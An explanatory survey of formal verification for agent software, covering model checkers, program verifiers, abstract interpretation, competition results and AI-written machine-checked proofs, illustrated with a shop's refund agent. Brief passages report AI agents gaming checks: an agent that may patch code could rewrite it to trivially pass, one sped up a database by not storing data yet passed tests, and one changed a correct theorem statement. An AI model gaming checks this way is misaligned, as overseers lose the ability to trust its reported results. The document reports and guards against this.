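Before language models, researchers used model checking on agents that followed written rules. Many of these agents had a belief-desire-intention design, in which the program stores the agent's beliefs, its goals (desires) and the goals it is currently pursuing (intentions). A belief is an entry in the program's data and can be false. The programmer also writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. For example, a plan could be triggered by the goal of refunding an order, require the agent to believe that the customer is verified, and then issue the refund.

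In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues checked agents of this kind with AJPF, a tool that runs the agent's actual program and backtracks to try every alternative. Whenever the agent took an action, AJPF tried every combination of the inputs the researchers had chosen to include. They used this in place of a detailed model of the physical world.

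Because of this simplification, the proofs cover only the agent's beliefs and choices. In one example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried under rubble. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. The proof fails if the person can move. The refund agent's beliefs can also differ from the facts, since verified(o) can be true when the user is a thief.

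They also checked software for satellites flying in formation, which its developers had not written with verification in mind. They ran the verification on a laptop.

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite gets into position; no thruster can fail | 33 | 10 s |
| A satellite gets into position or believes it has a broken thruster; any of three can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| A satellite gets into position despite a repairable thruster fault; only one can fail | 2,890 | 7 min |
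| A lead agent moves four satellites from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

Each result also assumes that certain things go right, for example that a satellite receives a plan when it asks for one. For the thruster repair, allowing faults in all three thrusters made the model too large to build in a reasonable time. But the method found errors that simulation and hardware tests had missed. In one case, the satellite had no plan for receiving a report of another broken thruster after it had already aborted a manoeuvre, so the developers added one.

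MCMAS can handle far larger models because it works symbolically, on a description of the agents rather than their running code. Lomuscio and colleagues report using it without difficulty on business processes with up to 10^12 states. MCMAS also checks claims about what agents know. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent as the current one. In one test, a group of diners uses a protocol to find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without revealing which one. MCMAS took 14 seconds to verify that the protocol keeps the payer's identity secret among 60 diners. With 20 diners it took less than a second, while another symbolic checker, MCK, took 13 hours.

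The shop might also run any number of copies of its agent at once. SAIL's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers an experimental version of MCMAS for systems with an unlimited number of agents.

MCMAS checks a description that a person or a compiler has to produce, and either can get it wrong. AJPF avoids this risk by checking the code that will run in operation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends belief-based agents partly because AJPF checks that code beforehand, without slowing the agent down.

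All this was possible because people could read the agents' rules. Dennis and her colleagues went through the satellite code and listed every input that could affect a decision. They could write properties about beliefs because the program stored each belief under a name. A language model has no line of code for "the customer is verified", and its input can be any text. The model of the refund agent avoids this problem by allowing every call, so it can't show whether the agent makes sensible choices. Other tools analyse neural networks directly, or check the workflows that engineers build around language models.

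### Program verifiers and their solvers

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Both check code one function at a time, for all possible values. The programmer states what can be assumed true when each function starts and what must be true when it ends. The verifier turns the code and these statements into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to an SMT solver.

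In the refund gate, the function that issues refunds may assume `refunded ≤ paid`, and it must guarantee the same when it ends. The solver looks for values that satisfy the assumption and the gate's test but break the guarantee. For the faulty gate, it has to satisfy:

`refunded ≤ paid ∧ m ≤ paid ∧ refunded + m > paid`

A price of 100, an earlier refund of 60 and a new refund of 60 satisfy all the conditions, so the verifier rejects the code. In the correct gate, the middle condition is `refunded + m ≤ paid`. No values satisfy both that and the last condition, so the verifier accepts the code. This result covers every price and any number of refunds, although the verifier never lists any states. Verus also requires a proof that each sum fits into its machine integer, so it would reject the version of the gate whose sum wraps round to a negative number.

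A "yes" from these tools means the code keeps its guarantees for all inputs its assumptions allow. A "no" is less informative than a model checker's, because the solver's values may describe a state the program can never reach. For example, suppose the gate tests seen(o), the total from the last lookup, and the harness correctly updates seen(o) and refunded(o) together. Unless the programmer has stated that the two are always equal, the solver can set seen(o) to 0 and refunded(o) to 60, and the verifier then rejects a correct program. After a timeout, the program may be right or wrong.

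### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. An abstract interpreter runs a program on approximate descriptions of its values, such as intervals, instead of the values themselves.

Suppose the gate computes a new total, checks that it is at most 100, and then stores it. At the start, the refunded total is in the interval [0, 0]. One approved refund can bring it to anything from 10 to 100, so the combined interval is [0, 100]. Another pass through the code gives [0, 100] again, so the analysis stops, having proved Rule 2 for a conversation of any length.

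The result can depend on how the programmer writes the test. The version that avoids wrapping, `m ≤ paid − refunded`, is correct, but a simple interval analysis rejects it. The analysis records that the old total and the refund are each at most 100, but not that the refund limit falls as the old total rises, so it calculates that the new total could be 200. An analysis that also records inequalities between variables can prove the rule, but takes more time and memory.

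With the faulty gate, the upper end of the interval would climb from 100 to 200 to 300 and so on forever. When a bound keeps growing, abstract interpreters therefore replace it with infinity, a step known as widening. If the tool also tracks verified and unverified customers separately, it can then prove Rule 1 for the faulty gate after a few passes, whereas the explicit model checker would have searched forever. The proof works because the total for an unverified customer stays at 0.

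If an abstract interpreter reports that a property holds, it has proved it, but if it reports a possible violation, somebody has to investigate whether the violation is real. Timeouts are less of a problem than in the other families because widening forces the analysis to end, although a large program can still exhaust the available time or memory.

### The 2026 verification competition

The annual Competition on Software Verification is a good measure of how well fully automatic tools work on ordinary code. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on 74 verifiers, many of which combine several of these techniques. The main test set had 36,402 tasks in C, each a program with a property to check, such as "this function is never called" or "the program always ends". Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task.

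A tool earned two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported bug. It lost 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. For many tasks, the tool also had to supply a witness, such as an invariant or a failing run, and another program had to confirm the witness before the answer counted.

| Verifier and rank | Tasks | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
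| UAutomizer, first in C | 36,402 | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker, second in C | 36,402 | 21,632 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic, third in C | 36,402 | 16,158 | 2 | 3 |
| JBMC, first in Java | 1,731 | 1,033 | 1 | 13 |

CPAchecker solved the most C tasks of these three but came second because the scoring balances the categories and gives more points for proofs than for bug reports. It still left about 40% of the tasks without a confirmed answer. In the category drawn from real systems, such as Linux device drivers, the winner solved 1,920 of 4,394 tasks.

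The leading C verifiers rarely give wrong answers. UAutomizer gave three wrong proofs and 11,686 correct ones. However, iekke came third on concurrent programs with 22 wrong proofs and 44 false alarms. A verifier can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound. Error rates are probably higher on unfamiliar code than in the competition, because the competition tasks are public and teams could fix their tools after seeing trial results.

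The competition also shows that abstract interpretation can be fast and accurate. Goblint, which uses it, produced 10,364 correct proofs and no wrong ones in 24 hours of processor time, whereas UAutomizer needed 200 hours for its 11,686. But approximate analysis can also produce many false alarms. On one group of 6,789 correct programs, the bug-finding tool Infer scored −104,028 (SV-COMP, 2026). Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer raised more than 6,500 of them. Infer took part without its developers' support, and they built it to find likely bugs in large codebases, not to prove programs correct.

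### Adding probabilities

Neither refund rule limits how often an impostor passes the identity check. Suppose the shop estimates that an impostor who guesses has a 2% chance of passing each check, and the harness allows three checks per conversation. The agent chooses whether to check again or give up, and chance determines the result of each check. A system that combines choices with random outcomes in this way is a Markov decision process.

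Let p(n) be the highest probability that the impostor passes when n checks remain, over all the ways the agent could choose. With no checks left, p(0) = 0. Otherwise:

`p(n) = max(0, 0.02 + 0.98 · p(n − 1))`

The 0 stands for giving up. The other expression adds the chance of passing this check to the chance of failing it and passing a later one. This gives 2% for one check, 3.96% for two and about 5.9% for three. So whatever the language model does, a guessing impostor passes in at most 5.9% of conversations. Without a limit on the number of checks, the bound would be 100%, because an agent that keeps checking will eventually let the impostor through.

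The tools PRISM and Storm solve such equations for much larger models. If the shop asks whether the risk is below 6%, a "yes" covers every way the agent could behave. If the answer is "no", the tool can also return a strategy, which is a rule for choosing actions, that raises the risk to 6% or more. A single run wouldn't be enough, because it can't disprove a claim about probability. These tools often approximate the probability step by step. Some methods track a lower and an upper bound, so they give a usable range even if they run out of time. Simpler methods can stop too early and report a probability that is too low.

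The result is only as reliable as the shop's numbers. The calculation treats the three checks as independent guesses, but a thief who has the customer's details passes the first one every time.

Probabilities are useful where a strict guarantee would be unrealistic. Dennis and colleagues proved that a satellite reaches its position if its plans always succeed. Nobody can promise that, so they suggested combining such results with probabilities. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes automatically translating a description of the agent into a PRISM model. The agent could then query the model while running to compare the likely consequences of its options.

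### What people still have to supply

Someone has to choose how much detail the model includes. Dennis and colleagues note that a coarse model may be far from the real system, while a detailed one may be too hard to analyse. A model checker also cannot find problems that the model omits, such as a repeated network message that pays a customer twice.

Program verifiers also need loop invariants. Suppose the harness calculates the refunded total by adding up a payment log:

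```
total := 0
for i from 0 to n − 1:
    total := total + log[i]
```

The log can have any length, so the verifier cannot try every case. The programmer supplies the invariant that before each pass, total equals the sum of the first i entries, and the verifier proves it by induction. When the loop ends, i equals n, so total is the sum of the whole log. The invariant `total ≥ 0` is also true and easy to verify, but it is too weak to prove Rule 2. The competition tools have to find strong enough invariants without help, which is one reason they run out of time.

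People may also have to help when the solver stalls. If the shop pays refunds in other currencies, the harness multiplies amounts by an exchange rate. No algorithm can settle every formula that multiplies unknown whole numbers, so the solver relies on heuristics, which may settle one formula at once and run forever on a nearly identical one. The programmer can break the problem up, for example by first proving that if one amount is no larger than another, it stays no larger after both are converted at the same rate. The programmer has to understand why the code is correct to find such a step. Sometimes a proof that used to pass will time out after a small, unrelated edit.

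Even running a verifier takes expertise, since each one has its own setup, commands and specification format. AI agents can now do some of this work. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz gave the coding agent Claude Code instructions for finding, choosing and running verifiers. When asked to check the memory safety of a program that used linked lists, the agent looked up the competition results, picked the top-ranked verifier for such programs and ran it. Without the instructions, it found no verifier on the computer, so it tested the program with the compiler's built-in checks and declared it safe. The program was safe, but such checks cover only the runs actually tried. The evaluation covered five use cases with one model, and Beyer and colleagues had not yet added a step to confirm the verifiers' answers independently.

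## Proofs written by AI and checked by machine

Automatic verifiers sometimes need someone to supply an idea, such as a loop invariant or an intermediate step, before they can finish a proof. Language models can now supply many of these ideas. They can also write proofs in a proof assistant's language, much as they write Python, and the assistant's kernel checks these proofs exactly as it would check a person's.

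### How the loop works

In this example, the shop uses the refund harness that tests seen(o), the total from the last lookup, and correctly updates seen(o) and refunded(o) together. The shop gives an AI agent the definitions and the theorem for Rule 2 and asks for a proof in a proof assistant.

The agent might start with a short script: use induction on the list of calls, then try the arithmetic tactic on every case. This works for lookups, identity checks and blocked refunds. For an allowed refund, the assistant returns an error and the goal that remains:

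```
h1 : refunded o ≤ paid o
h2 : seen o + m ≤ paid o
⊢ refunded o + m ≤ paid o
```

The harness around the agent puts this message into the model's next prompt. The model proposes the lemma `seen o ≤ refunded o`. The proof assistant accepts the lemma's proof, but the inequality points the wrong way, so the goal stays open. On the third attempt, the model tries `seen o = refunded o`, shows that every call preserves it, and uses it to turn h2 into the goal. The kernel then checks the complete proof.

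### Why an unreliable prover is enough

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann considers writing proof scripts one of the best uses for language models. In *Prediction* (2025), he argues that it does not matter if a model hallucinates, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

If only one attempt in 100 is a valid proof and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid proof in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. If the checker is sound, it rejects the invalid attempts, so they do no harm beyond the money spent on them.

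Now suppose that the theorem is false, and that a human reviewer reads the attempts and overlooks the mistake in one out of 100. By the same calculation, there is a 99.3% chance that the reviewer accepts a proof of a false theorem somewhere in the 500. An AI that can try again cheaply therefore needs a stricter checker than a mathematician who submits one proof a year. (Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a theorem tends to repeat its mistake.)

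When an agent fails to produce a proof, a sound checker does not show whether the theorem is false or the model has not found the right idea. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, reports that agents often spend days trying to prove a false property, but find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. An agent told to prove Rule 2 for the faulty gate, which ignores earlier refunds, could waste days, so it makes sense to ask first for a sequence of calls that breaks the rule.

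### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Frontier Red Team and the verification company Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries were not written with verification in mind.

The libraries had no formal specifications, but they did have fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library. A tool called a fuzzer runs it on a great many generated inputs and looks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the team turned such tests into theorems:

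1. The pipeline compiles a library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds checks that stop the program at an invalid memory access or an undefined operation, which could otherwise corrupt data unnoticed.
2. The pipeline combines the machine code with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
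3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

In simplified form, each theorem looks like this:

`∀ input. ∀ env. size(input) < 64 MB ⇒ run(program, input, env) ends normally`

Here env stands for everything the model of Linux does not specify, such as the operating system's responses and the layout of memory. Ending normally means the program stops without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Because of the checks added in the first step, a theorem about crashes also rules out the memory errors that attackers exploit. Some fuzz tests also check that the program's output is correct. If a test compresses and decompresses its input, and stops with an error unless the result matches the original, the theorem guarantees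 that the result always matches.

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can only try a tiny sample. The proofs cover all of these inputs and helped uncover bugs that fuzzing is unlikely to reach, including some that occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

An agent that is allowed to change the program could also cheat by rewriting it so that it trivially cannot crash. The team therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

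### The scale and the bugs

The team applied the pipeline to 239 entry points, the functions at which a fuzz test starts, and found hundreds of bugs. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines of Rocq. According to the report, a typical program has 18,000 RISC-V instructions and its proof has about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

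The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs are about 900 times as long as the seL4 proof, which took about 20 person-years. But most of these theorems only rule out crashes and failed checks, while seL4's theorem describes everything the kernel does. The speed is impressive mainly because the work covered so many unrelated programs without help from their developers.

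Claude also proved two deeper results in the same project. The first is that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. The second, proved with Verus, is that an interpreter Claude wrote in Rust for part of Python follows a formal description of the language. A proof cannot establish that this description matches the Python people use, so the team compared the interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases.

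### What the fuzz-test proofs cover

Each theorem covers one single-threaded RISC-V program, modelled with a fixed memory budget and no libraries loaded while it runs. It does not cover hardware faults or bugs that arise when threads interleave. Most people also run these libraries on other processors, in machine code that the proofs do not cover. The 64 MB memory limit is easier to change, since the team can raise it and run the proof again. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, as well as proofs for those that needed no changes to the code.

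Lim and colleagues' more basic objection is that a fuzz test usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, so the theorem doesn't cover the other ways programs use the library. In an example they constructed, a function that reads chunks of data from a stream should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it limits it to the total length of the stream. If a program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test reads only once, so the theorem about it is true and the pipeline can prove it despite the bug.

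The faulty refund gate has the same bug, because it compares each refund with the full price instead of the amount not yet refunded. Neither a test that issues one refund per conversation nor a proof about that test would expose the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of test program, which decodes its input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. A proof about such a program covers everyone who uses the library correctly. This proof is harder to find because the prover must reason about sequences of any length and about data that persists between calls. They have released such programs for 29 libraries as a challenge to AI provers. The proof about the refund gate already has this form, because it assumes the model may make any call at any time.

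### Writing the program, the specification and the proof

In the fuzz-test project, both the programs and the intended behaviour existed beforehand. The benchmark CLEVER asks for more. It has 161 small programming problems, each described in English, and for each one the AI has to:

- write a formal specification in Lean;
- prove it equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote and the AI had not seen when writing its own;
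- write a program;
- prove that the program meets the reference specification.

In the original evaluation, which had a ten-minute limit, no system completed all four steps on more than one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters repeated the evaluation in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) with three coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. All three had tools to search Lean's mathematical library and read Lean's error messages. The best agent completed 59 problems.

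That still looks like a poor result, until one sees where the other problems failed. In Claude Code's first run, the equivalence step ended as follows:

| Outcome, as Claude Code reported it | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved the two specifications equivalent | 59 |
| Reference specification wrong | 66 |
| Two different but defensible readings of the English | 22 |
| Its own specification wrong | 9 |
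| Both specifications wrong | 1 |
| Ran out of time | 4 |

An agent has a reason to blame the reference, so Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude Code's solutions and sent their findings to the benchmark's creators. After combining several runs, they listed 80 references as arguably wrong, and the creators accepted all of them. When the given material was sound, the three agents solved 75.2% to 96.2% of problems from start to finish.

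The agents were therefore better at proving than the original scores suggest. People had made mistakes in half of the specifications for short textbook-style exercises. Giving the agent more guidance did not remove the ambiguity. Claude Code was asked to list every reasonable reading of the 105 problems it had not yet matched, and it produced 290 specifications, only 15 of which were equivalent to the reference.

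Larger tasks are still harder. *P³* (2026) tests a method in which an agent plans the program and its proof together. With this method, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74.6% of the tasks in Verina and 48.1% of those in AlgoVeri, two benchmarks of single functions, but 22.2% of tasks taken from real code libraries, where several functions have to work together. Without this planning, the model solved 13.9% of the library tasks, so part of the difficulty lies in organising the work rather than in the individual proof steps.

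### An interpreter built without human help

One larger project did succeed without human intervention. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent the requirements for a program that carries out all 47 instructions of the basic RISC-V set in software. After that, no human wrote or edited the specifications, code or proofs.

The agent first separates calculation from input and output. It writes the calculations as functions in Rocq, along with specifications and proofs, and a tool then translates the verified functions into C++. One example is JALR, an instruction that jumps to a computed address and stores the address to return to. The agent specified that the return address is the current address plus four, that the new address is the computed sum with its last bit cleared, and that this last bit is always zero. It also specified that memory and all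 other registers stay unchanged. Without that condition, a version of JALR that jumped correctly but corrupted memory could have met the specification.

With Claude Opus 4.7, the agent finished within 30 minutes. It produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, from which the tool generated 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed 265 tests and ran on 98.2 million fuzzing inputs over 12 hours without crashing or hanging.

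The guarantee is narrower than "a correct RISC-V interpreter". Fang and Xiong assume that the translation to C++ preserves behaviour, and they tested but did not verify the handwritten-style C++ that the agent generated around the verified core. An AI also wrote the specifications and the 265 tests. If it misread the RISC-V manual, the code, specification and tests could all contain the same error and still be consistent with one another.

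Fang and Xiong gave an agent using Dafny the same task and the same 30 minutes, but it did not complete the verification. They attribute this to the error messages, because Rocq displays the remaining goal, whereas the Dafny agent kept running into solver timeouts. This is only one project, and they do not claim that Rocq is better in general. Still, the refund proof illustrates the advantage. The open goal contained refunded(o), the known fact contained seen(o), and the missing step was a link between the two. A timeout would have given the model much less information about what was missing.

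### Larger systems with people in charge of the specification

For more ambitious claims, people have stayed involved. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, working on unmodified machine code for 64-bit ARM processors. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications in Lean, and a team of other agents then searched for proofs without human help. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.

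The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. People don't have to read the proof, because the proof assistant's kernel checks it, but they have to be able to trust those 26,000 lines. That is about three times the length of seL4's C code, although the processor description can be reused for other programs.

Claude Code also wrote proofs about the compiled kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the researchers had to set out the overall plan in substantial detail and help design the intermediate specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as the paper, but they did not have to read the proofs. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of RISC-V they used. When Claude Code was new,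 Galois found that it could complete many proof steps alone but needed a person to manage the project. This still seems to be true for a system like xv6.

These projects also show that the limits of the fuzz-test proofs can be overcome. The xv6 proofs cover memory shared between processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86, a processor family that is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. That project also combined AI models with expert guidance.

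Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that finding a formal proof is no longer the main limit once the statement to be proved is settled. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude took 11 days in 2026 to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

### The cost compared with human work

Category Labs provides a rare case in which an AI proof can be compared with one that people had already done. The Monad blockchain orders transactions before executing them, so it accepts a payment based on an account balance that is a few blocks old, and the money may be gone by the time the payment is executed. The design therefore reserves part of each balance for fees, and the company wanted to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee.

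People wrote the Rocq proof by hand in July 2025, when AI agents were still poor at Rocq, and it took four person-weeks. Category Labs would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the work, leaving less than one person-week for people. The people who made this estimate know the proof but have not repeated the work to measure it. The estimate also leaves out the cost of computing and the agents' running time, which may be days.

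Most of the remaining work is in the specification and in connecting it to the code. The original proof was about a mathematical model of the design and assumed seven properties of the rest of the system. The programmers wrote the actual check afterwards, in C++, and made a mistake that crashed a node on the test network. The mistake came from a change elsewhere in the code that altered what reading a balance meant, which the model did not include. The company later proved that the C++ function matches the model, and says that doing so earlier would have caught the bug.

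Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly missed this bug when it had only the C++ code and the design document. When given the function's formal specification, it first produced an incorrect proof sketch, then found the bug when asked for a counterexample. A precise specification can help find bugs before anyone has a proof, and an agent can look for counterexamples much faster than it can write a proof in Rocq.

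### What remains of the contrast between manual and automated proof

Until recently, a team had to choose between a proof assistant, which is more general, and an automatic verifier, which takes less labour. An AI prover works in the proof assistant's language, so it can use the same inductions and general theorems as a person. It can also redo a proof when the code changes, as Claude did for each library it patched. Repairing the proofs after a single change to seL4 once took people a year.

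Automatic verifiers still have one advantage, which is that a model checker with enough time and memory will either prove or refute a property of a finite model, while an AI prover may stop without an answer. The $100 refund example has only 12 states, so checking it doesn't require a language model. A language model becomes useful when the shop wants to prove the result for every price, every number of orders and every length of conversation, and does not want to employ a proof engineer.

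The shop still has to state what it wants. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case close to the refund agent. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it does not yet show whether the code is correct. To show that, someone has to choose which properties to prove, under what assumptions and at what level of detail.

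An AI agent could draft those as well. But the English wording of Rule 1 leaves open whether one identity check covers all of a customer's orders, and the agent could prove either version given a gate that matches it. The shop has to read the theorem to find out which version its software implements.

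## What a checked proof still takes on trust

When a kernel accepts a proof, it confirms that one formal statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. The shop wants to know whether its agent will pay out money that it shouldn't. To rely on the proof for this, the shop has to trust that the formal statement expresses its rule, that the formal model matches the software it runs, and that the checker rejects invalid proofs. In 2026 people found failures of all three kinds, often with the help of AI.

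### The statement

The statement consists of the theorem and every definition it uses. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Fermat's claim was about positive whole numbers. Lean's ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formula is false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the formula. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without anyone noticing the mistake.

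Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake with the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He replaced an exact equation with a subtraction of natural numbers, which in Lean gives 0 when the number being subtracted is the larger one. As a result, 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. A separate calculation covered 999,998 even numbers, and 3 and 3 add up to only one of them, 6.

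The shop could easily make the same mistake. "The amount left to refund is never negative" sounds like a fair version of Rule 2:

`paid(o) − refunded(o) ≥ 0`

This formula is true of every gate because, with Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. If the faulty gate pays $120 on a $100 order, 100 − 120 is 0, and the formula still holds.

A theorem can also be worthless because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark for AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. One system was given an argument with a planted error: if 3^x is 5, then 3^(x+2) is 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45.) Its translation restricted x to the natural numbers, for which 3^x is never 5, so the false step became provable. The benchmark's creators found silent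 corrections like this in every specially trained translator they tested, and the problem was worst in those best at translating correct statements.

Other theorems are true and useful but cover less than people assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that it does.

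Even when Lean checks the right theorem, the Lean proof may differ from the written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found such a difference in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow. The Lean check therefore gives no assurance that the written argument is valid. The paper also shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program finishes, so no translator can get every text right.

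Finally, people may leave a requirement out of the specification. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The new version passed the tests. It would also have passed formal verification against a specification that covered only the behaviour the tests checked.

### How well AI translates rules

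If the shop asks a language model to turn its rules into formulas, it needs to know how often such translations are right. Dantas and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey, report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning on one planning benchmark. PDDL is a language for describing planning problems to a solver. The lower figure comes from *Planetarium* (2024), where 94.4% of GPT-4o's descriptions looked valid but only 24.8% were correct.

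The 24.8% is a poor guide to current models because it dates from July 2024 and the benchmark covered only three simple settings, such as stacking blocks. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty. Newer results are better but still show many errors. Tolmach and Klaus cite a 2026 study in which 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level Lean statements compiled, while 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, language models wrote specifications for Verus that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Other models that reviewed these specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

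A successful compilation is therefore weak evidence that a translation is right, and a second model's approval is not enough, so someone has to read the formulas. This takes a few minutes for the two refund rules, but some statements are very long. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean in October 2026, rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, including those of the 26 exceptional groups known as sporadic groups. The Xena post says that its writer has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. The strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. The shop can't rely on this reasoning, because a wrong version of Rule 2 may be easier to prove than the right one.

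The shop can, however, test its formulas on cases where it knows the answer. A trace with $120 refunded on a $100 order must violate the formal version of Rule 2, and an attempt to prove the rule for the faulty gate must fail. The version with the subtraction fails both tests. Evaluating Karazoupis's statement at 20 likewise revealed its error, since 3 and 3 do not add up to 20.

An AI prover might also change a correct statement, as Spiwack's agent sometimes did. Lean has a tool to catch this, called comparator, which *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes as a judge for untrusted proofs. A person fixes the statement in advance, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. It cannot check whether the person chose the right statement.

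### The model

The model is the formal description of the software and everything it depends on. The attempt to formalise the Claude Agent SDK shows why it matters where this description comes from. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude write the formal version in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. This led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that appear only when events happen in a particular order).

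Tolmach and Klaus point out that when Claude reads TypeScript and writes a Lean model of it, the model is Claude's interpretation of the code. It may leave out an error path, or assume that a function never starts again before its previous call has finished. Such errors do little harm in bug-finding, because engineers can check each suspected bug in the real code. But a proof about an inaccurate Lean model may not apply to the code, and no one could tell that from the proof.

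Suppose the refund harness contains this code:

```
if verified[o] and refunded[o] + m <= paid[o]:
    wait for pay(o, m)
    refunded[o] = refunded[o] + m
```

The language model requests a $60 refund on a $100 order, then requests another $60 while the harness waits for the payment service. The recorded refund total is still $0, so the gate approves both refunds and the shop pays $120. The proof of Rule 2 still succeeds if the formal model treats the test, the payment and the update to the total as a single step.

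Language models often write descriptions that look right but don't match the code. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from the benchmark SysMoBench. Claude was asked for a TLA+ description of the database Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent, and returned essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A model's description of another system, ZooKeeper, kept outdated votes that the real code overwrites. Frontier models scored nearly 100% on syntax in this benchmark, but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

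Tolmach and Klaus recommend that a program with fixed rules do the translation, ideally a verified one. Correcting a wrong rule repairs every translation that used it, whereas correcting a language model's output repairs only that output. A check that takes less work is to run the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This can reveal where they differ, but it can't prove that they agree. For the refund harness, the inputs should include calls that arrive while a payment is still in progress, or the comparison will miss the bug above.

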